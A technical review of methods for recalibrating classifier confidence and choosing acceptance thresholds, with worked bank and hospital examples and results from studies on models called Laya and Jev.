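*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for calculating when a developer has tested enough, rather than for finding errors faster. The developer runs a system on random tasks and records each new type of failure. The method gives an upper limit on the probability that the next task will produce a type not yet seen. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of tests, so 4 such types in 2,000 tests give 0.2%. Li and colleagues'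 limit stays valid however often the developer checks it and whenever testing stops. On records of real coding agents, it was tighter than limits based on Good–Turing.

A company could apply the method to a classifier by counting only errors with confidence above its acceptance threshold as failures. If no failure has occurred, though, every failure type is unseen, and supporting a limit of 0.1% on the failure rate still takes roughly 3,000 accepted cases, as many as a random test needs.

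*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) does nearly the opposite of searching for confident errors. It uses expert labels for the cases where a model is least certain, and guarantees, with a chosen probability, that no more than a set share of the labels in the finished dataset are wrong. The guarantee applies only to the overall error rate, so with a limit of 1% on 10,000 cases, 100 labels could be wrong, all of them on confident predictions.

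All the searches also depend on a reliable labeller, and a model may be a poor substitute for a person. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited 400,000 labels on scanned documents and found frequent errors that followed a consistent pattern. A model trained on these labels learned the pattern and gave the wrong labels high confidence, so software that looks for disagreement between model and label could not establish the error rate.

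The Standardized Discovery Ratio and adversarial distance are both harder to apply to typed decision models. The ratio needs accurate values of 1 − confidence, but Jev rounds its confidence scores. For 100 answers at 1.00, the expected number of errors could be anything from 0 to 0.5. Adversarial distance relies on small numerical changes to the input, which have no obvious equivalent in text. The earlier test of changing only the option labels might substitute for it, but would find only errors that depend on wording.

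A company can test a search on its own model before relying on it. The test needs a set of accepted cases with trusted labels, including confident errors from earlier random audits. The company hides the labels, gives the search and a random sample the same number of labels to reveal, and compares the number of errors each finds with the number expected from the model's confidence scores. Errors from customer complaints are less suitable because customers tend to report the kinds that are easy to notice.

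## Training and recalibrating a classifier for costly decisions

Once a search has shown where a classifier makes confident errors, its developers can retrain it, correct its confidences, or do both. If they retrain it, they first have to decide whether to account for how bad each kind of error is during training or afterwards. Suppose a hospital classifier detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, and a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The developers can make errors on pneumonia images count 99 times as much in the training loss, or they can train with ordinary log loss and then flag every image with a pneumonia probability above 0.01.

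### Costs in training or costs afterwards

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that putting the costs into training is safer because the classifier is then trained for the task it will perform. They trained a 121-layer network to tell apart chest diseases in 91,324 X-rays, and a vision transformer to classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each time, they gave one class 99 times the weight of every other class, and they ran each version five times.

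For comparison, they trained the same networks without weights and adjusted the probabilities afterwards. If w is the weight of a class and q its probability, the adjustment is

adjusted probability = w × q / (sum of w × q over all classes)

With two classes and a weight ratio of 99, a pneumonia probability of 0.01 becomes 0.5, so choosing the class with the higher adjusted probability is the same as using a threshold of 0.01 on the original probability. The table shows the average weighted loss on test images (lower is better) and the utility (higher is better). Utility is the total weight of the correctly classified images divided by the number of all images.

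| Class with 99 times the weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, later adjustment | Utility, weighted training | Utility, later adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cats, CIFAR-10 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
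| Maple trees, CIFAR-100 | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Ordinary training followed by adjustment gave a lower loss than weighted training in every row, even though weighted training had minimized that same loss. The decisions improved less than the probabilities, and for two of the diseases they did not improve at all. Without the adjustment, ordinary training did worse than weighted training on pneumonia, so the classifier has to account for the costs either during training or afterward.

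For both methods, the researchers report results from the point in training that scored best on the test images, which makes both methods look better than they are. In earlier work on a two-class version of the pneumonia task, three of the four researchers found only small effects, and they suspect that the problem grows with the number of classes. Autor and colleagues published the study as a working paper without peer review.

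### Why weighting can weaken learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing between learning to tell cases apart and learning which probabilities to report for them, both of which happen during training. Weighting corrects the reported probabilities, but it can reduce how much the loss falls when the classifier gets better at telling cases apart.

Suppose a two-class classifier gives every image in a batch a pneumonia probability of 0.45, but could learn to split the batch into two halves with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.60. Under ordinary log loss, learning this split lowers the average loss by 0.046. If pneumonia images are given a weight of 1.98 and the others 0.02, a ratio of 99 with an average of 1, the best outputs for the two halves are 0.977 and 0.993. These are so close that learning the split lowers the average loss by only 0.002. Training follows the slope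 of the loss, so the weighted loss does little to move the classifier toward the split.

One could object that the hospital doesn't need this distinction, since it would flag both halves anyway. But weighting adds little where the decision is close. For small differences around a probability q, it multiplies the fall in loss by

w₁ × w₀ / (w₁ × q + w₀ × (1 − q))

where w₁ is the weight of pneumonia and w₀ that of the other class. With the weights above, this factor is 0.04 at q = 0.45, exactly 1 at the break-even probability of 0.01, and never more than 2 below it. If features that separate 0.30 from 0.60 also help to separate 0.005 from 0.02, weighted training loses something useful and gains almost nothing in return. If the easy distinctions need little learning, weighting might do no harm, as Autor and colleagues concede.

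The experiments compare end results, so they don't show that this mechanism is responsible. Noise from rare cases may contribute. Only 0.3% of the training X-rays show pneumonia, so about 95% of training batches of 16 images contain no case, and a single case dominates any batch that has one. But cats make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, where the loss improved most in relative terms, so rare cases can't be the whole explanation.

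### When the classifier is too simple

*Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency* (Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe, 2026) gives a case in which no threshold can correct a small model trained without accounting for the costs of errors.

In their example, applied to the bank, the classifier receives two numbers for each payment: x, the evidence that the payment is legitimate, and s, how noisy that evidence is. For legitimate payments, x averages s, and for fraudulent ones it averages −s, with a standard deviation of s in both cases. If the two kinds are equally common, the probability that a payment is legitimate is 1/(1 + e^(−2x/s)). This exceeds 0.99 when x is more than 2.30 × s, so the bank should release a payment above x = 0.23 when s is 0.1, but only above x = 2.30 when s is 1. This boundary is a straight line, so a linear classifier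 could represent it.

Ordinary training doesn't produce that line. The two classes are mirror images, so the best linear classifier under log loss uses x but not s. Changing the threshold then moves the cut-off on x for all payments. A cut-off of 0.23 releases some of the noisiest payments at a probability of 0.61, and a cut-off of 2.30 holds back almost all the safe ones.

Finocchiaro and colleagues prove that training with a weighted hinge loss can find the best decision boundary. The hinge loss is zero for cases classified correctly by a clear margin, and for the rest it grows in proportion to how far they fall short of that margin. The proof assumes that the model can represent the best boundary, along with a milder technical condition. Weighted log loss, which Autor and colleagues tested, needs stronger assumptions. The researchers report that cost-sensitive training also generally does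 better on public datasets, particularly with very simple models, though the proof's assumptions are hard to verify there.

The two studies are compatible. A large network can represent the probabilities well, so how much it learns about the cases matters most. A very small model can't, so it matters which part of the problem it gets right. Even then, developers often have an alternative to weighting. For example, if the bank's developers added x/s as a third input, a linear classifier trained without costs would give the exact probabilities.

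For most costly decisions, training without costs is the better starting point. It produces probabilities that a company can reuse when a cost changes, whereas a weighted classifier needs retraining or a conversion, and a classifier trained with hinge loss produces no probabilities. Weighting makes sense when the model has to stay very simple, the costs are fixed and the developers have compared both versions on held-out cases. Applying the break-even threshold to the output of a classifier trained with weighted log loss counts the costs twice. In the hospital example, where that threshold is 0.01, an output of 0.5 already corresponds to a probability of 0.01.

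### Three ways to recalibrate

Applying the costs after training works only if the probabilities are accurate. Recalibration adjusts the classifier's confidence scores to better match how often it is right, using labelled cases that it did not train on. This leaves the classifier unchanged, so it also works for a hosted model.

Suppose the bank has 1,000 such payments, which the classifier called legitimate at five levels of confidence. Its average confidence was 0.917, but only 853 payments were legitimate.

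| Stated confidence | Payments | Legitimate | Share legitimate | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 250 | 185 | 0.740 | 0.707 | 0.745 | 0.740 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 170 | 0.850 | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.840 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 166 | 0.830 | 0.867 | 0.865 | 0.840 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 282 | 0.940 | 0.949 | 0.937 | 0.940 |
| 0.9999 | 50 | 50 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 1.000 |

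The first two methods work on the log-odds of the confidence c, L = ln(c/(1 − c)). A confidence of 0.80 has log-odds of 1.39, and one of 0.9999 has log-odds of 9.21.

*Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds by one number, the temperature T:

new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−L/T))

A program tries many values of T and keeps the one, here 1.57, that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled cases. Changing T never changes the predicted class. With more than two classes, the program divides all the raw scores by T before the softmax. If only the final probabilities are available, raising each to the power 1/T and dividing the results by their sum has the same effect.

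*Platt scaling* fits two numbers, a slope a and an offset b:

new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × L + b)))

In the example, a is 0.508 and b is 0.366. The offset lets Platt scaling lower high confidences a lot and low ones only a little, so at 0.80 it comes closer to the true share than temperature scaling does.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher stated confidence should never get a lower corrected one, and it needs no formula relating the two. It starts from the observed shares and merges neighbouring groups whose shares are in the wrong order, until the shares never fall as confidence rises. Here the payments at 0.95 did worse than those at 0.90, so it merges the two groups and gives both their combined share of 336/400, or 0.840.

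All three corrections prevent the largest loss. Payments with a stated confidence of 0.99 were legitimate only 94% of the time, so at a cost ratio of 99 the bank would lose an average of $5.00 on each one it released. Recalibration lowers their confidence well below the break-even level of 0.99, and the bank releases only the 50 payments in the top group.

### A top group without errors

Isotonic regression gives the top group a confidence of exactly 1 because all 50 payments in it were legitimate. If the true share of legitimate payments in this group were 98%, there would still be a 36% chance of seeing no fraud among 50 payments, so this result is weak evidence that the true share is 100%.

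At a confidence of 1, the break-even rule accepts a payment however large the possible loss. With the bank's usual costs, the 50 payments earned $50 in fees, but the first later fraud in this group costs $99. Over many releases, the bank loses an average of $1.00 per payment. After isotonic regression, XGBoost also made errors at a confidence of 1 on ten of the 15 datasets described earlier.

A simple repair is to add one imaginary right prediction and one imaginary wrong one to every step. The top group then gets a probability of 51/52, or 0.981, and the bank keeps those payments frozen. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, suggest limiting the output to between 0.02 and 0.98 instead. That is safe, but the software would never act at any cost ratio above 49, however many labels the company collects.

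### Why one temperature can leave the tail wrong

Temperature scaling lowered the bank's average confidence from 0.917 to 0.845, close to the true share of 0.853. But it still gives the top group a confidence of 0.997, which implies an error rate of about 0.3%. The true rate is 2%, so the bank again releases the payments at a loss.

Temperature scaling leaves the group's confidence too high mainly because no single temperature suits both ends of the confidence range, not because of bad luck in the sample. If one of the 50 payments had been fraudulent, matching the true rate, isotonic regression would have given the group 0.98. The best temperature would have risen only from 1.57 to 1.60, leaving the group's confidence at 0.997, because the other 950 payments largely determine the temperature. Bringing 0.9999 down to 0.98 requires a temperature of 2.37, which would turn 0.80 into 0.64 when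 the true share is 0.74.

Platt scaling has a second adjustable parameter, but it also extends a smooth curve into a region with few labelled cases. In the example, it assigns the top group a probability of 0.994, which is also too high. A company that acts only on probabilities above 0.99 therefore has to check the accepted cases separately, regardless of how well calibrated the classifier is on average.

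### Costs inside the recalibration

Ordinary recalibration treats overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size as equally bad. *Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* weights them differently. Its example penalizes underestimating a cancer risk five times as heavily as overestimating it by the same amount. The penalty for a predicted risk of 70% is then 0.1 if the true risk is 60% and 0.5 if it is 80%. Averaging these penalties over confidence bins gives a cost-weighted version of the expected calibration error (ECE).

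One way to reduce this cost is to choose the temperature, or Platt's two numbers, by trying many values and keeping the cheapest. The paper also introduces a method called MetaCal, which works in three steps:

1. Train 100 classifiers on random resamples of the training data, so that each case gets 100 estimates of its probability.
2. Sort the estimates and pick one according to the two prices. If underestimating costs five times as much, this is the estimate that five-sixths of the others do not exceed.
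3. Train a final model to predict the chosen estimates.

With decision trees, MetaCal had a lower cost than uncorrected probabilities on all five public datasets. On the breast cancer dataset, for example, the cost was 0.058 instead of 0.082. With random forests, which combine many trees, MetaCal lowered the cost on four datasets but raised it from 0.060 to 0.125 on credit-card defaults.

The paper also reports that isotonic regression raised the cost on all five datasets with decision trees, and attributes this to the method ignoring the prices. That can hardly be the main cause. On the credit-card data, the cost rose from 0.010 to 0.450, which at these prices means the probabilities were off by at least nine percentage points on average. The researchers set aside data for temperature and Platt scaling but describe no such step for isotonic regression. If they fitted it to cases the tree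 had already trained on, it would have learned from accuracies far higher than the tree achieves on new cases.

This kind of recalibration suits probabilities that people read and react to, such as a risk score given to a patient, but it is wrong for the break-even rule. For the bank, overstating the probability that a payment is legitimate is the expensive mistake. With a price ratio of 99, MetaCal would choose the lowest of the 100 estimates for each payment, and applying a threshold of 0.99 would count the same costs twice. The rule needs the average of the estimates because expected value is linear in the probability.

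The bank can also use costs to guide recalibration, because confidences far from the threshold need not be accurate. It could compare several recalibrations by their clipped Brier scores. Or it could skip the corrected probabilities and find the cut-off that gives the lowest total cost on the labelled cases.

### Recalibrating Laya

Khan and Misri tried both approaches in November 2026 on the released English version of Laya, the typed decision model with published weights. They used 1,065 items, mostly support messages, hardware reports and customer opinions. A language model wrote and labelled all of them, and a second model agreed with 94% to 99% of the labels, depending on the set. The researchers grouped the questions as Laya does, by type and number of options.

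| Group | Items | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Best temperature, applied on top of Laya's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among 3 to 5 options | 681 | 68.7% | 0.633 | 0.75 |
| Choice among 11 or more options | 270 | 72.2% | 0.947 | 4.20 |
| Score with 3 to 5 levels | 89 | 58.4% | 0.667 | 1.03 |
| Yes/no | 25 | 96.0% | 0.843 | 0.47 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) over all items was 0.073, but the first group's underconfidence partly cancelled out the second group's severe overconfidence. The average of the four groups' own ECEs was 0.143. Part of the miscalibration came from the temperature setting. Laya's files specify a temperature of 0.10 for questions with 11 or more options, which would multiply the logits by ten. The software raises the temperature to 0.5, but that still sharpens probabilities that need flattening.

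Using a single temperature for all items raised the overall expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.073 to 0.173. Using one temperature per group lowered the average ECE across groups from 0.143 to 0.073. Both results come from five-fold cross-validation, in which each fold was corrected with temperatures fitted on the other four.

#### What it saved

To express the result as a cost, Khan and Misri assign 1 to a wrong accepted answer, 0.1 to passing an item to a person, and 0 to a correct answer. Compared with passing the item to a person, accepting an automatic answer therefore saves 0.1 when it is right and loses 0.9 when it is wrong. This gives a cost ratio of 9 and a break-even confidence of 0.90.

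| Policy | Cost per item |
|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 0.306 |
| Best single cut-off, original confidences | 0.103 |
| Pass every item to a person | 0.100 |
| Best single cut-off, recalibrated confidences | 0.090 |

Using Laya was slightly worse than not using it before recalibration, but afterwards it saved a tenth of the cost of full review. When review cost 0.15, recalibration saved more, at 0.028 per item.

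Most of this gain came from treating the groups separately. When the researchers left the confidences alone and chose a cut-off for each group, they saved nearly as much. With a target error rate of 10%, separate cut-offs accepted 45.4% of items and a single cut-off on recalibrated confidences accepted 46.3%, compared with 6.9% for a single cut-off on the original confidences. None of the three reliably kept errors below the target. The choice between recalibration and separate cut-offs is mainly practical, since recalibration lets the company keep one cut-off for the whole system instead of one for each group.

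Neither approach removes confident errors that look just like correct answers. Of the 184 items in the second group with an original confidence of at least 0.99, only 82.1% were right. The new temperature lowered their average confidence to 0.830, close to their actual accuracy, but hardly any of them are worth accepting at that accuracy when the cost ratio is 9. Safely accepting more of them would require a model that is better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

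The size of the correction also depends on rounding. The recorded probabilities had four decimals, and 99% of items in the second group had at least one option at exactly 0. The best temperature ranged from 2.25 to 4.20 depending on which small number replaced those zeros, though the resulting calibration error hardly changed. Jev rounds to two decimals, so the problem would be worse there. Developers who have access to the raw scores should record them.

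### Labels from the place of use

How well recalibration works depends on how closely the labelled cases match the ones that follow. Khan and Misri's items came from seven sets. When they fitted the temperatures on six sets and tested them on the seventh, the group average of the ECE fell only to 0.099 instead of 0.073, and calibration got worse on two of the seven sets. When they repeated the test on 33 versions of the model, recalibration helped 31 when items from every set were available, but only 21 when a whole set was missing.

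Changes in writing style do similar damage. On four of the sets, converting the text to capital letters reduced Laya's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised the group average from 0.170 to 0.260. A correction fitted on the normal text lowered the average to 0.169, and one fitted on the capitalized text lowered it to 0.116. The old correction thus achieved 63% of the reduction possible with new labels.

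*Operational Calibration*, the 2019 study by Li, Xu and colleagues that also uses the break-even threshold, presents a method for correcting a classifier's confidence with a small number of labelled cases from the place where it is in use. The method spreads each label's effect to cases that the network represents in a similar way, so a few labels can correct the confidence for a whole group of cases.

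A simpler version treats the old confidence as if it came from a certain number of earlier cases, m:

new confidence = (m × old confidence + new cases that were right) / (m + new cases)

Suppose a partner starts sending the bank payments, and the classifier gives many of them a confidence of 0.99. The bank sets m at 50 and labels 40 of these payments, of which 36 are legitimate. The new confidence is (49.5 + 36)/90, or 0.95, which is high enough to act on at a cost ratio of 9 but not at 99. Forty labels were enough to show that 0.99 was too high, but they would have been too few to confirm it if it had been right.

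### Choosing a method

Khan and Misri measured how many labels each method needs. Temperature scaling came close to its best result with 10 labelled items per group. Platt scaling needed about 20 for a similar improvement, and isotonic regression about 80. With 40 or more items per group, Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling, and with up to 320 its average ECE was 0.046, compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling. These numbers come from one model and one small pool of artificial data, so they are only a rough guide.

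By the earlier rule of thumb, the company also needs about 3 × (1 + u) accepted cases without an error to show that acting at least breaks even, where u is the cost ratio. The last column of the table gives the highest u that the company could support if it checked as many fresh accepted cases as it used for fitting and found no errors.

| Labelled cases per group | Method | Highest cost ratio the check could support |
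|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | None, review the whole group | About 2 |
| 10 to 40 | Temperature scaling for each group | 2 to 12 |
| 40 to 300 | Platt scaling for each group | 12 to 99 |
| 300 to 3,000 | Platt scaling, or isotonic regression with the added imaginary cases | 99 to 999 |
| More than 3,000 | Whichever does better on fresh cases near the threshold | Above 999 |

A company with 100 labels per group and a cost ratio of 9 can use Platt scaling and start accepting answers after a successful check on fresh cases. If the cost ratio is 99, recalibrating with the same labels will still help reviewers decide which cases to look at first. But a corrected confidence of 0.995 would depend more on the shape of the fitted curve than on observed outcomes, so the company should keep reviewing those cases until it has labelled about 300 of them.

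## Setting an acceptance threshold and checking that it holds in use

Suppose a company has recalibrated its classifier and labelled 2,000 new messages. It wants the lowest acceptance threshold at which at least 99% of accepted predictions are right, because a lower threshold leaves less work for the clerks. The obvious method, which Brom calls the point rule, is to choose the lowest threshold that reaches 99% on the sample. In his tests, the predictions accepted at thresholds chosen this way were often less accurate than the target.

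### Picked for its luck

If a threshold has a true accuracy of 98.8%, slightly below the target, and 500 messages in the sample pass it, six of them should be wrong on average. But in 44% of samples, five or fewer are wrong and the threshold looks good enough. A threshold with a true accuracy of 98.5% looks good enough in 24% of samples. The point rule starts with thresholds that are too low, so several inadequate ones can be accepted by luck before it reaches an adequate one.

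Brom gives a rough argument that the true accuracy among accepted cases will fall below the target about half the time. This accuracy usually rises gradually with the threshold, so the rule tends to stop where it is about equal to the target, and sampling error can leave it on either side. A larger sample makes the shortfall smaller, but not much rarer.

### A bound, a fixed order and a stop

A method called Learn then Test avoids this problem in four steps:

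1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the labels.
2. For each threshold, count the accepted cases and the errors among them, and calculate a lower bound on the accuracy. This is the accuracy at which a sample at least this good would occur only 5% of the time.
3. Test the thresholds from the highest down. Skip any that accept too few cases to pass even without an error (fewer than 299 for a target of 99%).
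4. Stop at the first threshold whose lower bound is below the target, and use the last one that passed.

The company's 2,000 messages might give these results:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Share right | Lower bound | Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 200 | 0 | 100% | 98.51% | Skip, too few cases |
| 0.99 | 500 | 1 | 99.80% | 99.05% | Pass |
| 0.98 | 700 | 2 | 99.71% | 99.10% | Pass |
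| 0.97 | 850 | 4 | 99.53% | 98.93% | Fail, stop |
| 0.95 | 1,100 | 5 | 99.55% | 99.05% | Not tested |
| 0.90 | 1,400 | 14 | 99.00% | 98.44% | Not tested |
| 0.80 | 1,700 | 40 | 97.65% | 96.95% | Not tested |

The point rule gives a threshold of 0.90, at which exactly 99% of the accepted messages were classified correctly. Learn then Test gives a threshold of 0.98, which accepts half as many messages.

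Stopping at the first failure makes it safe to test several thresholds on one sample. A threshold is inadequate if its true accuracy is below 99%. The company can choose an inadequate threshold only if the first inadequate one in the testing order passes, and that one has at most a 5% chance of passing. So the chance of choosing an inadequate threshold is also at most 5%, however many candidates are on the list.

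The Beta lower-bound rule uses nearly the same bound as Learn then Test but a different order. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After c right answers among n accepted cases, the true accuracy has a Beta(c + 1, n − c + 1) distribution. A threshold qualifies if at least 95% of this distribution lies above the target. This is the same as adding one imaginary right answer to the sample before calculating the Learn then Test bound, which makes little difference in a sample of this size.

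The order in which thresholds are tested matters more. The Beta rule examines every threshold and keeps the lowest that qualifies, even if a higher one failed, so it loses the guarantee. In the example, it chooses 0.95 and accepts 1,100 messages instead of 700. The messages between 0.95 and 0.97 may really be easy to classify, or the classifier may have made few errors on them by chance in this sample.

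A company can run both orders on its own sample and compare the results. Brom found that disagreement was often harmless, but not when the Beta rule's choice accepted far more cases. In three of his test settings, the disagreeing samples gave thresholds that accepted over ten percentage points more cases than those from the other samples. Between 17% and 98% of those higher-acceptance thresholds fell short of the target.

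### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction offers a different guarantee. For each labelled case, it calculates 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the true class. It then finds the value that about 90% of these numbers are at or below. For a new case, it lists every class for which 1 minus the probability is at or below that value. The software acts if the list contains exactly one class and abstains otherwise.

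If new cases resemble the labelled ones, the list contains the true class at least 90% of the time. But this figure covers all cases, including those on which the software abstains. Suppose the bank applies the method to 1,000 payments, half get a list with both "legitimate" and "fraudulent", and the method misses the true class in 100 cases. The 500 lists with both classes can't be wrong, so all 100 misses are among the other 500 payments, and the error rate among accepted predictions is 20%.

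The overall figure can also hide failures on a rare class. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention...* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested the method on 15 public datasets, including ones on card fraud, disease and equipment failure. With a target of 90%, the lists contained the rare class in only 30.5% of the cases where it was the correct answer. For failures in truck braking systems, the share was 0.8% with one family of classifiers.

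Calculating a separate cut-off for each class raised these shares to 92.2% and 89.8%, but it also raised the average abstention rate from 12.5% to 38.3%, so more cases needed review. Singh and colleagues also report large savings, but their cost figures are unreliable. They give the mean cost of the ordinary break-even threshold as 0.340 in one place and 0.510 in another. The lowest cost in their main comparison, 0.021 per case, can include almost nothing for review, even though that method sends 71.9% of cases to a person.

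Separate cut-offs would limit the share of frauds that the bank releases. If 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent and the bank releases 5,000 payments, a 10% limit allows an average of 10 frauds, or 0.2% of releases. If fraud becomes five times as common, the limit still holds but allows about 50 frauds, or 1% of releases. A bank that needs to limit the share of released payments that are fraudulent should use Learn then Test.

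### The rules in 190 evaluations

Brom tested the rules mostly on requests to a digital assistant, each with five possible intents. He labeled his results by how he had planned the analysis. *Confirmatory* claims are those he preregistered. *Registered* claims come from analyses he wrote before the runs but regards as exploratory. *Exploratory* claims are those he decided on after seeing data or did not register. *Descriptive* results are measurements without a test.

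Nobody knows a threshold's true accuracy in real use, so Brom let a set of labelled requests (2,000 in the main test) stand in for all future ones. He repeatedly drew a sample from the set, let each rule choose a threshold from the sample, and checked that threshold's accuracy on the whole set. A rule passed an evaluation if it was clear that at most 5% of its thresholds fell short of the promised accuracy, and failed if it was clear that more did. These exploratory results cover 190 evaluations, with each rule's average number of accepted cases per 1,000 in the last column:

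| Classifier | Evaluations | Point rule passed | Beta rule passed | Learn then Test passed | Accepted per 1,000 (point, Beta, Learn then Test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 18 | 5 | 18 | 18 | 659, 494, 478 |
| Laya as released | 82 | 5 | 78 | 82 | 277, 162, 89 |
| Laya after further training | 90 | 32 | 87 | 90 | 737, 686, 652 |

The point rule failed in 147 evaluations, the Beta rule in one, and Learn then Test in none. Another six evaluations of the Beta rule were too close to call. On average, 29% to 48% of the point rule's thresholds fell short, depending on the classifier, compared with 1.5% to 2.7% for the Beta rule and 1.0% to 1.7% for Learn then Test.

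The bounded rules achieved this record partly by accepting nothing, because a sample in which no threshold qualifies counts as meeting the target. With 250 labelled cases and a 99% target, neither bounded rule ever accepted a case. The point rule still chose thresholds, and 50% to 65% of them fell short of the target. Setting a separate threshold for each intent led to the same problem, because there were only about 17 labelled cases per intent. At a 99% target, the point rule fell short in 34% to 85% of tests, and the Beta rule accepted nothing.

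The safer rules also require more reviews. With the further-trained Laya, the Beta rule required about 14 more reviews than the point rule for each wrong action it prevented. With Jev, it required 78 to 92 more, so it is worthwhile there only if a wrong action costs at least as much as roughly 80 to 90 reviews.

Jev's rounding explains much of that loss. Four of Jev's 728 Portuguese answers at 1.00 were wrong, and the company can't remove those errors by setting a threshold above 1.00. A sample with four errors needs 913 accepted cases to support a claim of 99% accuracy. Lowering the threshold to 0.97 gives 819 answers with six errors, which is still too few answers to support the claim. In more than half of Brom's random splits, the Beta rule found no threshold for Jev that qualified at 99%.

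### New requests and extreme costs

Learn then Test's guarantee assumes that the labelled cases and the later ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival was equally likely. Brom checked how much this matters using about 3,000 new requests in each of two languages, taken from the same collection but outside the original sample (registered). Both bounded rules, one of which is Learn then Test, still worked in four of six cases but failed in the other two.

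One failure involved the further-trained version of Laya, whose accuracy fell from 97.5% on the original sample to 96.5% on the new requests. With a promise of 99%, 30% of the Learn then Test thresholds and 41% of the Beta rule thresholds fell short. The other failure involved the English version of Laya, which was about as accurate as before but ranked its answers differently. With a promise of 95%, 6.1% of the Learn then Test thresholds and 10.9% of the Beta rule thresholds fell short.

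A company that knows its costs could instead set its threshold at the break-even confidence, or at whichever value cost least on its labelled cases. Brom compared these options in exploratory tests, with the cost of a review set at 1, so sending every request to a person costs 1.00 per request.

| Classifier | Cost of a wrong action | Threshold | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 10 | Break-even | 0.248 |
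| Jev | 10 | Cheapest on labelled cases | 0.234 |
| Multilingual Laya, uncorrected | 10 | Break-even | 0.99 |
| The same, after temperature scaling | 10 | Break-even | 0.79 |
| Multilingual Laya, uncorrected | 100 | Break-even | 3.04 |
| The same, after temperature scaling | 100 | Break-even | 1.28 |
| Laya after further training | 100 | Break-even | 0.59 |
| The same | 100 | Cheapest on labelled cases | 0.90 |

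When a wrong action cost as much as 100 reviews, the multilingual Laya did worse than reviewing everything, even after temperature scaling. The last two rows again show selection by luck, because the threshold with the lowest cost on the labelled cases depended on a handful of errors and did worse than the formula on new cases. Temperature scaling can also raise the cost at this ratio. For the English Laya, the cost rose from 0.83 to 1.01 because five accepted answers were wrong instead of one. Brom calls this difference suggestive rather than established.

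### Typing errors

Ordinary typing noise invalidated most thresholds chosen on clean text (registered). In 12 combinations of language and noise, the further-trained Laya fell short of a 95% guarantee in 11 and Jev in nine, whether the Beta rule or Learn then Test had chosen the threshold. Yet noise lowered Jev's overall accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points on average.

A single typo could change a decision made with high confidence. Brom searched for the most damaging typos in 200 Portuguese requests, and one typo was enough to change the further-trained Laya's decision in 27.5% of the requests. The median confidence in those decisions before the typo was 0.9999. In English, "open temperature" was classified as a weather query with a confidence of 0.9993, but "open temprature" was classified as a request to play music. Adding noise to half of the training examples raised accuracy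 on noisy Portuguese text from 93.0% to 94.6% without measurably reducing accuracy on clean text.

Confidence was also a poor guide to how many words a decision depended on. In a Portuguese question about the time difference between California and New York, removing one word lowered the probability of the chosen intent from 0.997 to almost zero. In another request, with a confidence of 0.9999, no single word mattered. In a descriptive analysis of four configurations, the correlation between confidence and a measure of how well an explanation identified the important words ranged from −0.38 to +0.25. In a confirmatory test, estimates of a word's influence became unreliable when a model rounded to two decimals. Intervals meant to contain the true effect 90% of the time contained it only 55% to 72% of the time.

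### Other languages and subjects

Thresholds chosen on English requests met a 95% target for Jev in only eight of 51 other language versions of the same requests (registered). In the other 43, between 31% and 100% of the thresholds missed the target. The expected calibration error stayed between 0.009 and 0.030 in every language, so it did not reveal these failures.

In English, 96.2% of accepted answers were right, a margin of 1.2 percentage points above the promised accuracy. So the promise held in every language where accuracy was at most 1.1 points lower than in English, and failed in every language where it was at least 1.2 points lower. A company can calculate this margin before expanding to a new language, but it needs labelled cases in that language to find out how much accuracy it will lose.

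Choosing a threshold separately in each language helped Laya, though less than one might hope. As released, it kept the promise in 35 of the 51 languages with Learn then Test, compared with three for the point rule. But in the median language it then accepted only 45 of every 1,000 requests. (Each result comes from a single set of 1,000 test requests, so some failures may be due to chance.)

*XDecideBench* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) set thresholds on 250 English decisions and tested them in 11 other languages. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a threshold meant to allow 5% errors allowed 7.8% to 12.4% in German and French for the six models that could be assessed. For the weakest of these models, the error rate averaged 22.4% in Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu. The share of conformal lists that contained the true class, which was meant to be 90%, fell from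 90–92% in English to 65–76% in these four languages.

On requests to a digital assistant, the same approach mostly failed less dangerously, with far fewer requests accepted but error rates usually still near 5%. Jev accepted 46.8% of English requests and 10.8% of Swahili ones. This test had 60 intents and Brom's had five, so the English threshold here was strict enough to reject most of the harder cases. The threshold in Brom's test accepted over 99% of English requests, so it was too lenient to reject much.

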